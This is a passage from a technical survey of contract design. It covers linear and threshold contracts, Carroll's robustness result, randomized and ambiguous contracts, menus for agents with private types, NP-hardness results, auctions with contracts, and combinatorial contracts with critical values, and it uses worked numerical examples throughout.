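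Adding a threshold removes most of this loss. The same authors' earlier paper, *On the Performance of Linear Contracts* (2007), studies contracts that pay nothing below a certain output and a fixed share of everything above it. In one example, a plain share earns 49% of the optimal profit, while paying 87.9% of output above 4.09 earns 99%. Across a broad class of similar cases, contracts with a threshold earn at least 90%.

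Payroll records also provide some evidence. In *Incentives and Transactions Costs Within the Firm*, Ferrall and Shearer (1999) used the records of a copper mine that paid its teams a production bonus. They estimated how much more profit the mine could have made if it had known everything its workers knew. Half of the difference came from the missing information, and half from the simple form of the bonus.

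## When uncertainty favours simple contracts

So far the principal has known everything the agent can do. In practice she may know one or two ways of doing the job while the agent knows several more. Holmström and Paul Milgrom suggested in 1987 that linear pay rules are popular because they are robust, but doubted that a model in which the principal assigns a probability to every possibility could show this well. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) assigns no probabilities to what the principal does not know.

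### Carroll's premises

As before, both parties are risk-neutral, payments cannot be negative and the worst outcome is worth nothing. Carroll adds three premises:

- The principal knows some of the agent's actions, with their costs and outcome probabilities. At least one of them has positive welfare.
- The agent may have any other actions as well. An unknown action can have any outcome probabilities and any cost from zero upwards.
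- The principal judges a contract by the lowest expected payoff it could bring her, over all sets of actions that include the known ones.

The agent knows all his actions and chooses the best one for himself.

### What a fixed share guarantees

Suppose the principal knows one action, with expected reward R and cost c, and offers a share α large enough that αR exceeds c. The agent can always take the known action and net αR − c. If he does something else, it must net him at least as much, and since no action has a negative cost, his expected payment is at least αR − c too. The principal keeps 1 − α for every α she pays out, so her payoff is at least

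(1 − α)/α · (αR − c) = (1 − α)(R − c/α).

She cannot count on more than this, because the agent may have a free action with an expected reward just above R − c/α. That action would earn him slightly more, after costs, than the known action.

Multiplied out, the guarantee is R + c − (αR + c/α). The sum in brackets is smallest when its two terms are equal, which happens at α = √(c/R), and the guarantee is then (√R − √c)². For R = 100 and c = 25, the best share is one half:

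| Share | Principal's payoff if the agent takes the known action | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 0 |
| 40% | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 40 | 23.3 |
| 75% | 25 | 16.7 |

If the principal were sure that the agent's only alternative was to do nothing, she would pay him 25% and keep 75. But at 25% the agent only breaks even on the known action, so he would prefer any free action that produced even a small reward. At 50% he nets 25 from the known action, so he would switch to a free action only if it produced at least 50.

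When she knows several actions, she bases the share on the action with the largest √R − √c. In the website example this is the careful job, which gives a share of 58% and guarantees her only 1.07. If she knew every available action, she could earn 3 from a linear contract and 3.5 from the best contract.

### Why other contracts guarantee no more

Carroll's proof turns any contract into a linear one with at least as good a guarantee. The contract (0, 0, 3) from the website example illustrates the steps. Under it, the agent can net 0.5 from the passable job. The worst case for the principal is a free action that produces the outcome worth 7 with probability just over 1/6 and otherwise produces nothing. The agent prefers this action because it nets slightly more than 0.5 in expectation, and the principal keeps about 1/6 · (7 − 3) ≈ 0.67.

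Plotting the payment for each outcome against the outcome's worth gives the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (7, 3). The expected reward and expected payment of any action, known or unknown, are a weighted average of these points, so every action lies in the triangle they form. The worst case lies on the triangle's upper edge, the line from (0, 0) to (7, 3). Carroll uses that line as the new contract, which here pays the agent 3/7 of the outcome's worth.

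The new contract raises the payment for the middle outcome from 0 to 3/7 and leaves the other payments unchanged. The agent can now net 5/7 from the passable job instead of 1/2. The principal's payoff was at least 4/3 of the agent's pay under the old contract and is exactly 4/3 of it under the new one. Her guarantee therefore rises from 4/3 · 1/2 ≈ 0.67 to 4/3 · 5/7 ≈ 0.95.

The construction works for every contract worth considering. The line touches the region of possible averages at the worst case and passes on or above every payment. If the line is above zero at zero output, the principal can drop the constant payment without changing the agent's choice, which leaves a linear contract. If every known action other than doing nothing can produce every outcome, the linear contract is strictly better than the nonlinear one it replaces, so only linear contracts are optimal.

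### How much the premises matter

In the worst case, the agent produces something valuable at no cost, which looks far-fetched. Carroll shows that a linear contract remains best even if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of expected reward. If she knows that the minimum cost also depends on the variance of the reward, the best contract may include a term in the squared reward. The result requires only one unknown action, but that action must be able to take many forms. If the principal considers only slight variations on the known actions, the result no longer holds. And if the agent might profit greatly from a harmful action, such as stealing the whole output, no contract guarantees the principal anything.

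The principal's knowledge is also oddly uneven, since she knows the exact outcome probabilities of some actions but has no idea how likely it is that others exist. Carroll defends this by arguing that the risks of a given action depend on familiar physical events, whereas the range of possible actions may be too abstract to reason about in probabilities.

Few employers literally maximize their worst-case payoff. Carroll offers a looser reading, in which people who cannot describe their situation precisely settle for a rule that does reasonably well across a range of rough descriptions. This reading supports using a linear contract better than it supports any particular share. Carroll also warns economists against citing the theorem when they assume full knowledge and then allow only linear contracts, because the best share under those assumptions usually differs from the worst-case share.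 In the example above, it would be 25% instead of 50%.

The guarantee requires only that the agent's pay and the principal's payoff rise together and that the agent has at least one decent option. The claim that no other contract does better depends much more on what the principal considers possible, and economists have found related models in which the best fixed contract is not linear.

### When the principal knows only averages

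In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues reached the same conclusion assuming a different kind of uncertainty. Their principal knows all the agent's actions, their costs and expected rewards, and all the possible outcomes, but not the outcome probabilities. She again judges a contract by its worst case.

Suppose the worst outcome is worth nothing. A linear contract earns the principal the same amount under all probabilities with the given averages. Under some of these probabilities, every action leads to either the best outcome or the worst. With only those two outcomes possible, no contract earns her more than the best linear one. So no contract can guarantee her more than the best linear contract earns in every case.

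For example, the passable job might produce the outcome worth 7 with probability 4/7 and the careful job with probability 6/7, and otherwise both produce nothing. Their expected rewards are still 4 and 6, but under (0, 0, 3) the agent now prefers the passable job, and the principal earns 2.29 instead of 3.5. A share of 1/4 or 1/2 earns her 3 whichever probabilities produce those expected rewards.

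If even the worst outcome has some value, the principal should share only the value above it. In the earlier example with results worth 1 and 3, an action's average reward determines the probability of each result. Paying the agent two thirds of everything above 1 is then optimal and earns the principal 5/3, while paying a share of the whole reward earns only 1.

In the website example, the principal is guaranteed 3 if only the probabilities are unknown, but 1.07 if the agent may have actions the principal does not know about. Dütting and Talgam-Cohen asked in 2019 whether a single theorem could cover both situations. Dütting and colleagues explain in their 2026 introduction that the proofs at least have a common form. Each shows that, for any non-linear contract, there is a case in which that contract earns no more than some linear contract guarantees.

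### Drawing the share at random

Carroll compared only fixed contracts. He noticed that for any particular set of actions, some contract earns the principal more than her best guarantee, so she might gain by choosing her contract at random. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved that whenever the best fixed share is above zero, tossing a coin between that share and a slightly lower one guarantees her strictly more.

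Take R = 100 and c = 25 again, and let the coin set the agent's share at 50% or 30%, with the agent seeing the result before he acts. At 50%, the principal's worst case is that the agent has a free action producing about 50. At 30%, the known action nets him only 5, so a free action producing about 16.7 is enough to tempt him, and always offering 30% would guarantee the principal only 11.7. But an agent who has both free actions takes the more productive one under either share. The principal then keeps 25 or 35, which averages 30, and no other set of actions gives her a lower average.

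*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) derives the best lottery over contracts and proves that the principal loses nothing by using only linear ones. With one known action, her guarantee is the largest value of (αR − c)/(−ln(1 − α)) over α between 0 and 1. In the example this is about 38.2, against 25 for the best fixed share. She draws the agent's share from between 0 and 62%, and half the draws fall below 38%. The ratio of the lottery's guarantee to that of the best fixed share grows without limit as the cost of the known action approaches its reward.

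All this assumes that the draw cannot affect which actions the agent has. Kambhampati points out that a cautious principal may instead expect the worst case to depend on the result of the draw, and then Carroll's fixed share is still the best she can do. Kambhampati and colleagues find the lottery reasonable when the uncertainty concerns physical facts, such as which methods are feasible, since a draw just before the offer would not change them. That seems right for a single hire, but the cautious view fits better when the agent has time to develop new methods after seeing his share.

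### Agents who choose imprecisely

The principal may instead know the agent's actions but not trust him to pick exactly the best one. Bacchiocchi and colleagues model an agent who may take any action that gives him within δ of his best payoff, and they show that this uncertainty does not make linear contracts optimal. As δ shrinks to zero, the principal's best guarantee approaches what she would earn from a perfectly rational agent, and earning that much may require a non-linear contract. In the website example with δ = 0.07, the contract (0, 0, 3.21) guarantees her 3.325, while the best linear contract, which gives the agent a 26.75% share, guarantees her 2.93.

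Their method of protection gives the agent a share of what the principal would otherwise keep. This is the same as mixing the original contract with a linear one, so it still makes contracts more linear. Any protection also limits how much the principal can guarantee herself. To be certain of earning anything, she must make idleness worse for the agent than his best action by at least δ. He therefore nets at least δ, and her guarantee cannot exceed the highest welfare minus δ.

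Computing a contract is harder if the principal is unsure of the agent's costs, as she may be when paying an AI provider. Bacchiocchi and colleagues cite a 2024 result that, in this case, no polynomial-time algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best guarantee unless P = NP.

### Contracts that are vague on purpose

Uncertainty can also help the principal if the agent is the one who fears the worst. Many contracts are vague about what earns a reward, such as those that pay a programmer for "maintainable and efficient" code. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and Rashti, 2025) studies a model of such vagueness that Dütting, Feldman and two other colleagues proposed in 2024. The principal announces several payment rules without saying which one she will apply. The agent judges each action by whichever rule would make it least profitable for him. The principal's threat to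 use any of the rules is credible only if they all cost her the same in expectation when the agent takes the action she wants.

In their example, only the last of five outcomes is worth anything, and its value is 4:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 | Outcome 5 | Cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
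| Action 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Action 4 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2 |

With an ordinary contract, inducing action 4 costs the principal at least 4/3 and leaves her at most 2/3. She does better by paying nothing and earning 1 from one of the free actions.

Now suppose the principal announces that she will pay 4 for one of outcomes 2, 3 and 4, without saying which. For each free action, one of these outcomes has probability zero, so a pessimistic agent expects no pay from it. Action 4 produces each of the three with probability 1/6, so its expected payment is 2/3 whichever outcome she pays for, which exactly covers its cost. The agent takes it by the tie-breaking convention, and the principal keeps 4/3, the entire welfare.

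The principal's gain depends on the agent's pessimism. If he thought the three rules equally likely, he would expect 2/3 from any of the free actions and nothing from action 4 after costs. He could also protect himself by rolling a die to choose among the free actions. His expected pay would then be at least 4/9 under every rule, as long as the principal cannot pick the rule after seeing the roll. Randomizing helps the agent for the same reason it helped Carroll's principal.

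Ambiguous contracts can also induce more actions than ordinary ones. An ordinary contract cannot induce an action if some mixture of other actions gives the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost, whereas an ambiguous contract fails only if a single other action does so. For example, no ordinary contract can induce the web designer's fourth method, which costs 1.6, but the principal can induce it by promising either 7.2 for the middle outcome or 3.6 for the best one.

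With n actions, the principal never needs more than n − 1 rules, and each rule needs to pay for only one outcome. A long list of rules would be impractical, so Dütting, Feldman and Rashti limit her to k. To find the best k rules for a given action, they divide the other actions into k groups. For each group, they compute the cheapest ordinary contract that makes the agent prefer the given action to every action in the group. They then add a constant to the cheaper contracts so that all cost the same. With two rules in the example, the principal earns 10/9.

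Allowing even one rule fewer than n − 1 can halve her payoff. A limit on the number of rules can also make the best contract harder to find. The problem takes polynomial time with a single rule or with no limit, but it is NP-hard with two rules. Dütting, Feldman and Rashti prove the hardness result by showing that a fast algorithm for the two-rule case would also solve a known NP-hard problem, dividing jobs among machines so that the last machine finishes as early as possible.

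## Large outcome spaces and private information

Solving one linear program per action is fast if the table of outcomes is short and the principal knows which table describes the agent. Either condition can fail, because a salesperson with 50 products can sell any of 2⁵⁰ combinations, and a freelancer usually knows his skills better than his client does.

### Outcomes made of many parts

*The Complexity of Contracts* studies the salesperson's case. The agent sells m products, each with its own value to the principal. Each of the agent's n actions, such as a marketing strategy, gives every product some probability of being sold, independently of the others. An n × m table holds all these probabilities, but the linear program for the cheapest contract has 2ᵐ unknown payments, one for each set of products that could be sold.

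The contract can still be short, since some optimal contract pays for at most n − 1 combinations, but finding those combinations can be hard. If the agent only chooses between working and shirking, the principal pays for the combination with the largest likelihood ratio. This ratio multiplies one factor for each product, so she can maximize each factor separately. She therefore pays when the products that effort makes more likely to sell all sell and the others do not. With three actions, she has to compare the action she wants with a weighted mixture of the other two. The mixture's probabilities do not split into factors, and finding the best contract becomes NP-hard.

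If the number of actions is unlimited, guaranteeing the principal any constant fraction of her best payoff is NP-hard. The proof starts from a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables and clauses, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. Each variable becomes a product, and the variable is true if the product sells. Each clause becomes a low-effort action that leads only to sales results violating that clause. The action the principal wants sells each of these products with probability 1/2, so it can lead to any result.

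If some assignment satisfies every clause, the matching sales result can occur only if the agent took the desired action, so the principal can pay for that result alone and keep the entire welfare. If every assignment violates about an eighth of the clauses, each result is almost as likely under the average low-effort action as under the desired one, so seeing it gives her almost no evidence of the agent's effort. One further product carries all the reward and follows the equal-revenue pattern from the worst cases for linear contracts. In this second case, with c levels of effort, she can keep only about 1/c of the welfare. Telling the two kinds of formula apart is NP-hard, so computing a good contract is also NP-hard.

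The hard-to-find contract in this proof is also impractical. With m products, it pays for a result that occurs with probability 1/2ᵐ, so with 50 products the payment would be about 10¹⁵ times the agent's cost.

### Relaxed incentive constraints

The problem becomes easier if the agent accepts the recommended action whenever it gives him within δ of his best payoff, with expected rewards scaled to be at most 1. For any fixed number of actions, *The Complexity of Contracts* gives an algorithm that finds such a contract in time polynomial in m and 1/δ. The principal earns at least as much as under the best contract that satisfies the incentive constraints exactly. The algorithm computes likelihood ratios only to within a factor of 1 + δ, so the contract it finds may violate those constraints slightly.

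The principal can restore exact incentives by adding a share of her earnings to each payment, as in the protected contracts described earlier, so she doesn't have to rely on the agent's tolerance. This costs her at most a fraction √δ of her payoff plus √δ.

With many actions, guaranteeing more than 40% of the exact optimum is still NP-hard for a tolerance δ of up to about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The guarantee for linear contracts described earlier becomes useful at larger tolerances. For δ = 0.1, it is about 6% of the highest welfare, and the best share is easy to compute even with 2ᵐ outcomes.

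### Private types and menus

An agent's type is his private information about his costs and the outcomes his actions produce. The principal knows the possible types and how likely each is, but not which type the agent is. She can offer every type the same contract, or offer a menu of contracts from which the agent picks one before he starts work. A menu normally has one contract intended for each type, with terms that give no type a reason to pick another's.

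Suppose the website owner hires a freelancer who is equally likely to be a designer or a writer. The finished site attracts new customers, brings repeat orders or does neither. Either success is worth 12 to her.

| | New customers | Repeat orders | Neither | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer or writer, idle | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Designer, working | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Writer, working | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

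Effort raises the designer's chance of attracting new customers by 1/4 and costs him 1, so he needs a payment of 4 for that result. The writer needs 4 for repeat orders. If a single contract pays 4 for each success, both types work, but each is also paid for a result his effort does not affect. Expected pay is 3, and the owner earns 9 − 3 = 6. She would also earn 6 by paying for only one of the successes or by paying nothing, and no single contract does better.

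Now suppose the owner lets the freelancer choose in advance which success she will pay 4 for. A designer who chooses new customers and works nets 2 − 1 = 1. He would also get 1 by choosing repeat orders and not working, so he is indifferent, and by convention we assume he does what the owner prefers. The same holds for the writer. The owner pays 2 on average and earns 7, as much as if she knew the freelancer's type.

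The example needs three outcomes because, with only two, a menu never earns more than the best linear contract. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020) proved this in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*. They also found cases in which a menu earns almost twice as much as any single contract, and asked whether the advantage could be larger. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (2023) showed that it can grow in proportion to the number of actions.

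### Computing contracts for many types

The simplest method solves a linear program for each way of assigning one of n actions to each of T types, or nᵀ programs in total. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that even with five actions, no polynomial-time algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best single contract or the best menu unless P = NP.

Their proof uses a network in which each point has at most three neighbours. Each point represents an outcome worth 1 and two types of agent. One type can produce that outcome or a neighbouring one at a cost of 1/2, and the other can produce only the point's own outcome, at no cost. Paying 1/2 for an outcome motivates the costly types nearby but wastes 1/2 on the free type. The principal therefore wants to pay for as few outcomes as possible while including at least one that each costly type can produce. Finding the smallest such set is known to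 be hard. The proof rules out only very accurate algorithms, because the two payoffs that are hard to tell apart differ by about 0.03%.

Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022) showed in *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* that guaranteeing any constant fraction of the best menu's payoff is NP-hard, even with four outcomes and a fixed number of actions. The best menu can be computed in polynomial time if there are only two outcomes or the number of types is fixed. The best single contract, by contrast, can be computed in polynomial time for any fixed number of outcomes.

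Menus become easier to compute if the principal may use lotteries. In a randomized menu, the agent picks a lottery over contracts, the principal draws one and shows it to him, and he then chooses his action. Castiglioni and colleagues showed how to come as close as desired to the best payoff in polynomial time. The unknowns are probabilities rather than one definite contract per type, and both the principal's payoff and the conditions that make the agent choose the lottery meant for his type are linear in those probabilities. The resulting linear program can be solved because it has few constraints, despite its vast number of unknowns. There may be no best randomized menu, because the principal can sometimes keep gaining by increasing payments. The method also assumes that the agent is willing to choose a lottery before he knows which contract he will get.

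### One private number instead of many

Auction design problems are usually much easier when each bidder has one private number instead of several. In the corresponding contract model, the agent's private number is their cost per unit of effort. The effort each action requires and its outcome probabilities are known and don't depend on that cost. *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (2021) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for this model with a fixed number of actions, and left open whether one exists when the number of actions isn't fixed.

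Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design*, showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimal profit unless P = NP, even when agents' types differ only in one number, their cost per unit of effort. They convert any problem with K types, n actions and m outcomes into a one-number problem with K + 1 types, Kn + 1 actions and m + 1 outcomes. Each pairing of an old type with an old action becomes an action available to every new type. Costs and probabilities change exponentially from one type to the next, which keeps most types to the actions meant for them. A good contract or menu for the new problem can then be converted into one almost as good for the old problem.

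The known hardness results therefore carry over to the one-number model. Guaranteeing any constant fraction of the optimum is NP-hard for menus, and guaranteeing a fraction much better than 1/K is NP-hard for single contracts. Both results hold even under a regularity condition on the types that makes many auction problems easy. The best menu can also still earn more than the best single contract by a factor proportional to n. But these are worst cases built from exponentially spread numbers, so algorithms may still work well on ordinary problems.

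The problem is hard partly because limited liability rules out negative payments. Suppose instead that payments may be negative and that no action's outcome probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. The principal can then set the expected pay for each action separately. For any menu, she can write a single contract that gives each action the highest expected pay the menu offers for it. Every type of agent then chooses the same action as he would under the menu, so menus have no advantage over single contracts, and the best contract takes polynomial time to compute.

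Menus may be rare in practice. Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues quote the economists Bajari and Tadelis, who wrote that the descriptive literature on engineering and construction management suggests that menus are not used in those fields. Bajari and Tadelis added that the vast majority of contracts are variants of either a simple fixed price or reimbursed costs plus a fee.

### When a fixed share is nearly as good

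Linear contracts remain easy to compute with many types, but their guarantees weaken. Guruganesh and colleagues showed that if types differ only in their outcome probabilities, the best linear contract can fall short of the highest welfare by a factor that is at most proportional to n log T, and that this bound can be reached. If costs may differ too, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of types, even with two actions. *Bayesian Agency* (2021) argues that this comparison is too demanding because nobody can compute the optimum efficiently, and finds that linear contracts do well against those that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute.

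The result is more favourable when the agent's only private information is his cost per unit of effort. Alon, Dütting and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts*, showed that a fixed share then earns a constant fraction of the highest welfare if there is enough uncertainty about this cost. The highest welfare that an agent with cost c per unit of effort can produce, W(c), falls as c rises.

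Under a share α, an agent with cost c chooses the same action as an agent with cost c/α who keeps the whole reward, because dividing his payoff by α does not change which action is best. The reward he produces is therefore at least W(c/α), and the principal keeps a fraction 1 − α of it. Suppose the agent's cost is at most k with probability q. Each type with cost at most k earns the principal at least (1 − α)W(k/α), so she earns at least q(1 − α)W(k/α) on average.

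The condition is that types with costs above k/α contribute at least a fraction η of the total expected welfare. Their contribution cannot exceed W(k/α), so the principal earns at least

(1 − α) · η · q

times the highest expected welfare. The number of actions does not appear in this bound.

For example, suppose that higher costs are never more likely than lower ones, and that types with at most three times the lowest cost contribute no more than a third of the welfare. Then some linear contract earns at least a ninth of the highest welfare, or at least a quarter if the lowest cost is zero. These fractions are small, but they are measured against the entire welfare, which even the best menu may not capture.

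Uncertainty about the agent's cost can make a linear contract optimal. In the website example, when the cost per unit of effort was known to be 1, the best contract earned 3.5 and the best linear one 3. Suppose instead that this cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If the principal offers a share of 1/2, agents with costs below 1 do the careful job and the rest do the passable one, so the principal earns 1/2 · (6 + 4)/2 = 2.5 on average. By a theorem of Alon and colleagues, no menu earns more. The theorem applies whenever the cost is uniform from zero up to some maximum and an agent with twice the maximum cost would stay idle even if he kept the whole reward.

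A wide range of costs is not enough by itself. If the cost is uniform between 1 and 100 but only agents with costs barely above 1 are worth hiring, the principal in effect knows the type, and the equal-revenue cases arise again. The condition therefore depends on which types generate the welfare, and a principal has to know the agent's actions to check it. Even when the condition fails, a linear contract loses at most a factor proportional to n, however many types there are. The optimal menu may need as many contracts as there are types, and, oddly, the principal's profit under it can fall when agents' costs fall.

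### Unknown costs without probabilities

Sometimes the principal knows only a range for each cost and has no basis for assigning probabilities. For this case, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2024), in *Regret-Minimizing Contracts*, judge a contract by its regret. Regret here is the largest possible gap, in a single deal, between what the principal could have earned if she had known the costs and what she earns.

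If no action's cost is uncertain by more than δ, a single ordinary contract keeps regret on the order of √δ. Even randomized menus cannot improve on this order in the worst case. The method again adds a share of the principal's earnings to the agent's pay. The agent's best action under the true costs is within 2δ of the best under the assumed costs, so misjudging the costs has much the same effect as facing an agent who chooses imprecisely.

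Menus can reduce regret in some cases where lotteries do not, and vice versa. Finding the contract with the least regret is hard in general. Bernasconi and colleagues approximate it by choosing a limited number of representative cost lists, finding the best contract for those, and then adding a share of earnings to the agent's pay to protect against the costs in between. This is fast only if a small number of lists can represent the whole range.

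### Auctions that also set a contract

A principal with several candidates can let them compete. In *Auctions with Contract Design*, Bu, Jin and colleagues (2026) consider a platform that sells an advertising slot. Each advertiser privately knows how much the slot is worth to them and decides, before bidding, how much to spend on making a good advertisement. A better advertisement also benefits the platform, but the platform cannot see this spending. Losing bidders do not get their money back, so the risk of losing discourages investment. The winner pays the auction price and then receives a reward proportional to the advertisement's measured quality.

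In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, advertisers choose a more expensive investment level only if the slot is worth more to them than some threshold. As the number of bidders grows, the best reward per unit of quality approaches the full benefit the platform gets from it. With a single agent protected by limited liability, paying the agent the full benefit would leave the principal nothing. In the auction, bidders expect the reward and bid more for the slot, so competition returns much of the money to the platform. This is close to selling the project to the agent, which limited liability ruled out earlier, and it works because advertisers can pay up front.

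Bu and colleagues prove that first-price auctions lead to the same revenue and the same best reward if bidders with the same value behave alike. Their analysis covers only linear rewards. The result about passing on the full benefit applies to large numbers of bidders, so it offers less guidance to a client choosing between two or three freelancers.

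## One agent choosing a combination of tasks

A freelancer who builds a website also decides whether to test it on phones, write product descriptions, speed up the pages and so on. With n such tasks there are 2ⁿ combinations, so solving one linear program per combination is infeasible for 50 tasks. *Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2021) proposed a model that uses how the tasks interact.

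The project either succeeds, which is worth 1 to the principal, or fails, which is worth nothing. The agent picks any set S of tasks at a cost c(S), normally the sum of the individual task costs. The project succeeds with probability f(S), which is also the principal's expected reward. Extra tasks never lower this probability. With only two outcomes, a linear contract is optimal, so the principal only has to choose the share α of the reward to pay the agent. The agent chooses the set that maximizes αf(S) − c(S), and the principal expects (1 − α)f(S). With more than two outcomes, the same methods find the best linear contract, which may not be the best contract overall.

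In an example from *Combinatorial Contract Design*, three tasks add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the probability of success and cost 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The agent does a task if α times the task's contribution is at least its cost, so the critical values of α are 0.1/0.3 = 1/3, 0.1/0.2 = 1/2 and 0.4/0.5 = 4/5.

| Share | Tasks the agent does | Probability of success | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
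| 1/3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 4/5 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The best share is 1/2, which earns the principal 0.25. Task 3 contributes more than either of the other two and would raise welfare by 0.1. But the principal cannot pay for it separately, so to get the agent to do it, she would have to give him 4/5 of the reward from all three tasks.

### How tasks interact

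In this example, each task adds the same amount whatever else the agent does. In other projects, tasks partly replace or reinforce each other, and how hard it is to find the best share depends on which they do. Researchers had already classified such interactions for auctions in which bidders want bundles of goods.

| Class of reward function | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Each task adds a fixed amount. | The three tasks above |
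| Gross substitutes | If some tasks become more expensive, the agent has no reason to drop a task whose price stayed the same. | The agent drafts several slogans and the project uses only the best one. |
| Submodular | A task never adds more when the agent has already done more of the others. | Tasks 1 and 2 give 0.3 each and 0.5 together. Any set with task 3 gives 0.6. |
| XOS | The function is the maximum of several additive functions. | The site can target one of two markets. Tasks 1, 2 and 3 add 0.3, 0 and 0 in the first market and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 in the second. The owner picks the better market. |
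| Subadditive | Two sets together are worth no more than the sum of their separate values. | Any one or two of three tasks give 0.3, and all three give 0.6. |
| Supermodular | A task never adds less when the agent has already done more of the others. | A shop needs a catalogue and a payment page. Either alone gives 0, and both give 0.5. |

Each of the first five classes contains the classes above it, and each example in rows two to five lies outside the class above. The submodular example, from *Combinatorial Contracts*, shows how tasks with diminishing returns can fail to be gross substitutes. Suppose the tasks have prices of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.31. Tasks 1 and 2 together are worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 after subtracting their prices, slightly more than the 0.29 from task 3 alone. If the price of task 1 rises to 0.12, task 3 alone becomes the best choice, so the agent drops task 2 as well as task 1.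 The price of task 2 has not changed, but tasks 1 and 2 can be a better choice than task 3 only as a pair.

### Value queries and demand queries

A complete table of f would have 2ⁿ entries, so algorithms use queries to access f instead. A value query returns f(S) for one set S. A demand query takes a price for each task and returns a set S that maximizes f(S) minus the total price of its tasks. A small number of demand queries can always replace a value query, but the reverse does not hold for many classes of functions.

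The agent in effect answers a demand query whenever he responds to a contract. Dividing his payoff by α does not change which set is best, so maximizing αf(S) − c(S) is the same as maximizing

f(S) − c(S)/α.

This is a demand query in which task i has the price cᵢ/α. In the additive example, a share of 1/2 gives prices of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. Task 1 contributes 0.3, which is more than its price, task 2 contributes exactly its price, and task 3 contributes less than its price. As the share rises, all prices fall by the same factor.

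### Finding all the critical values

The best share is again either 0 or a critical value, so the principal can list the critical values and compare them. To find those between two shares L and R, the standard algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the agent's best responses at L and R. If they are the same, there is no critical value in between.
2. If they differ, find the share M at which the agent would be indifferent between these two sets. As before, this is the extra cost divided by the extra reward.
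3. If no third set gives the agent more at M, then M is the only critical value in the interval.
4. Otherwise, search the intervals from L to M and from M to R in the same way.

In the additive example, the agent does nothing at α = 0 and all three tasks at α = 1, so the first M is 0.6/1 = 0.6. The agent prefers tasks 1 and 2 at 0.6, so the search splits there. Between 0.6 and 1, it finds 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Between 0 and 0.6, it tries 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, where the agent prefers task 1 alone, and after one more split it finds 1/3 and 1/2.

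The number of queries is proportional to the number of critical values, so an exact solution can be found in polynomial time if demand queries are easy to answer and there are few critical values. According to *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2026), going through the critical values is still the only known method for computing exactly optimal contracts with a single agent. The number of critical values also affects how much data a principal needs to learn a good share.

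### Counting critical values for gross substitutes

Additive rewards have at most one critical value per task. Gross substitutes can have more, because the agent may drop a task and later take it up again. In another example from the survey, three tasks cost 0.0125, 0.0375 and 0.125. Done alone, they succeed with probability 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The probability is 0.55 for tasks 1 and 2 together, 0.5 for 1 and 3, 0.75 for 2 and 3, and 0.8 for all three.

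| Critical value | Tasks the agent does | Sum of cost ranks | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.2375 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.4125 |
| 0.5 | 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 0.4 |

The third column shows the sum of the ranks of the tasks the agent does, with tasks ranked from cheapest (1) to most expensive (3). Dütting, Ezra and colleagues used this sum to put an upper bound on the number of critical values.

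For gross substitutes, a greedy method answers every demand query by repeatedly adding the task with the largest gain after its price, until no task brings a gain. As the share rises, the result can change only where a tie occurs in the method. A tiny adjustment to the costs ensures that only one tie occurs at a time, without reducing the number of critical values. If the tie is between adding a task and stopping, the agent adds the task. If it is between two tasks, he swaps one for the other, and the new task has the higher cost because the cost of his best response rises with the share.

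The sum of ranks therefore rises by at least 1 at every critical value. It cannot exceed 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2, so there are at most that many critical values, or 1,275 for 50 tasks. Some gross-substitutes functions have a number of critical values proportional to n². The greedy method needs only value queries, so the whole computation does too.

### Tasks that reinforce each other

Supermodular rewards are even easier in one respect, because the agent only adds tasks as his share rises. Suppose he dropped a group of tasks that was worth its cost at a lower share. At the higher share, he would get a larger part of what the group adds, and the group would be at least as productive because he would combine it with at least as many other tasks. Dropping it therefore cannot make him better off. Since he only adds tasks, there are at most n critical values. Known algorithms for minimizing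 submodular functions can compute his best response, and the result still holds if the costs are submodular.

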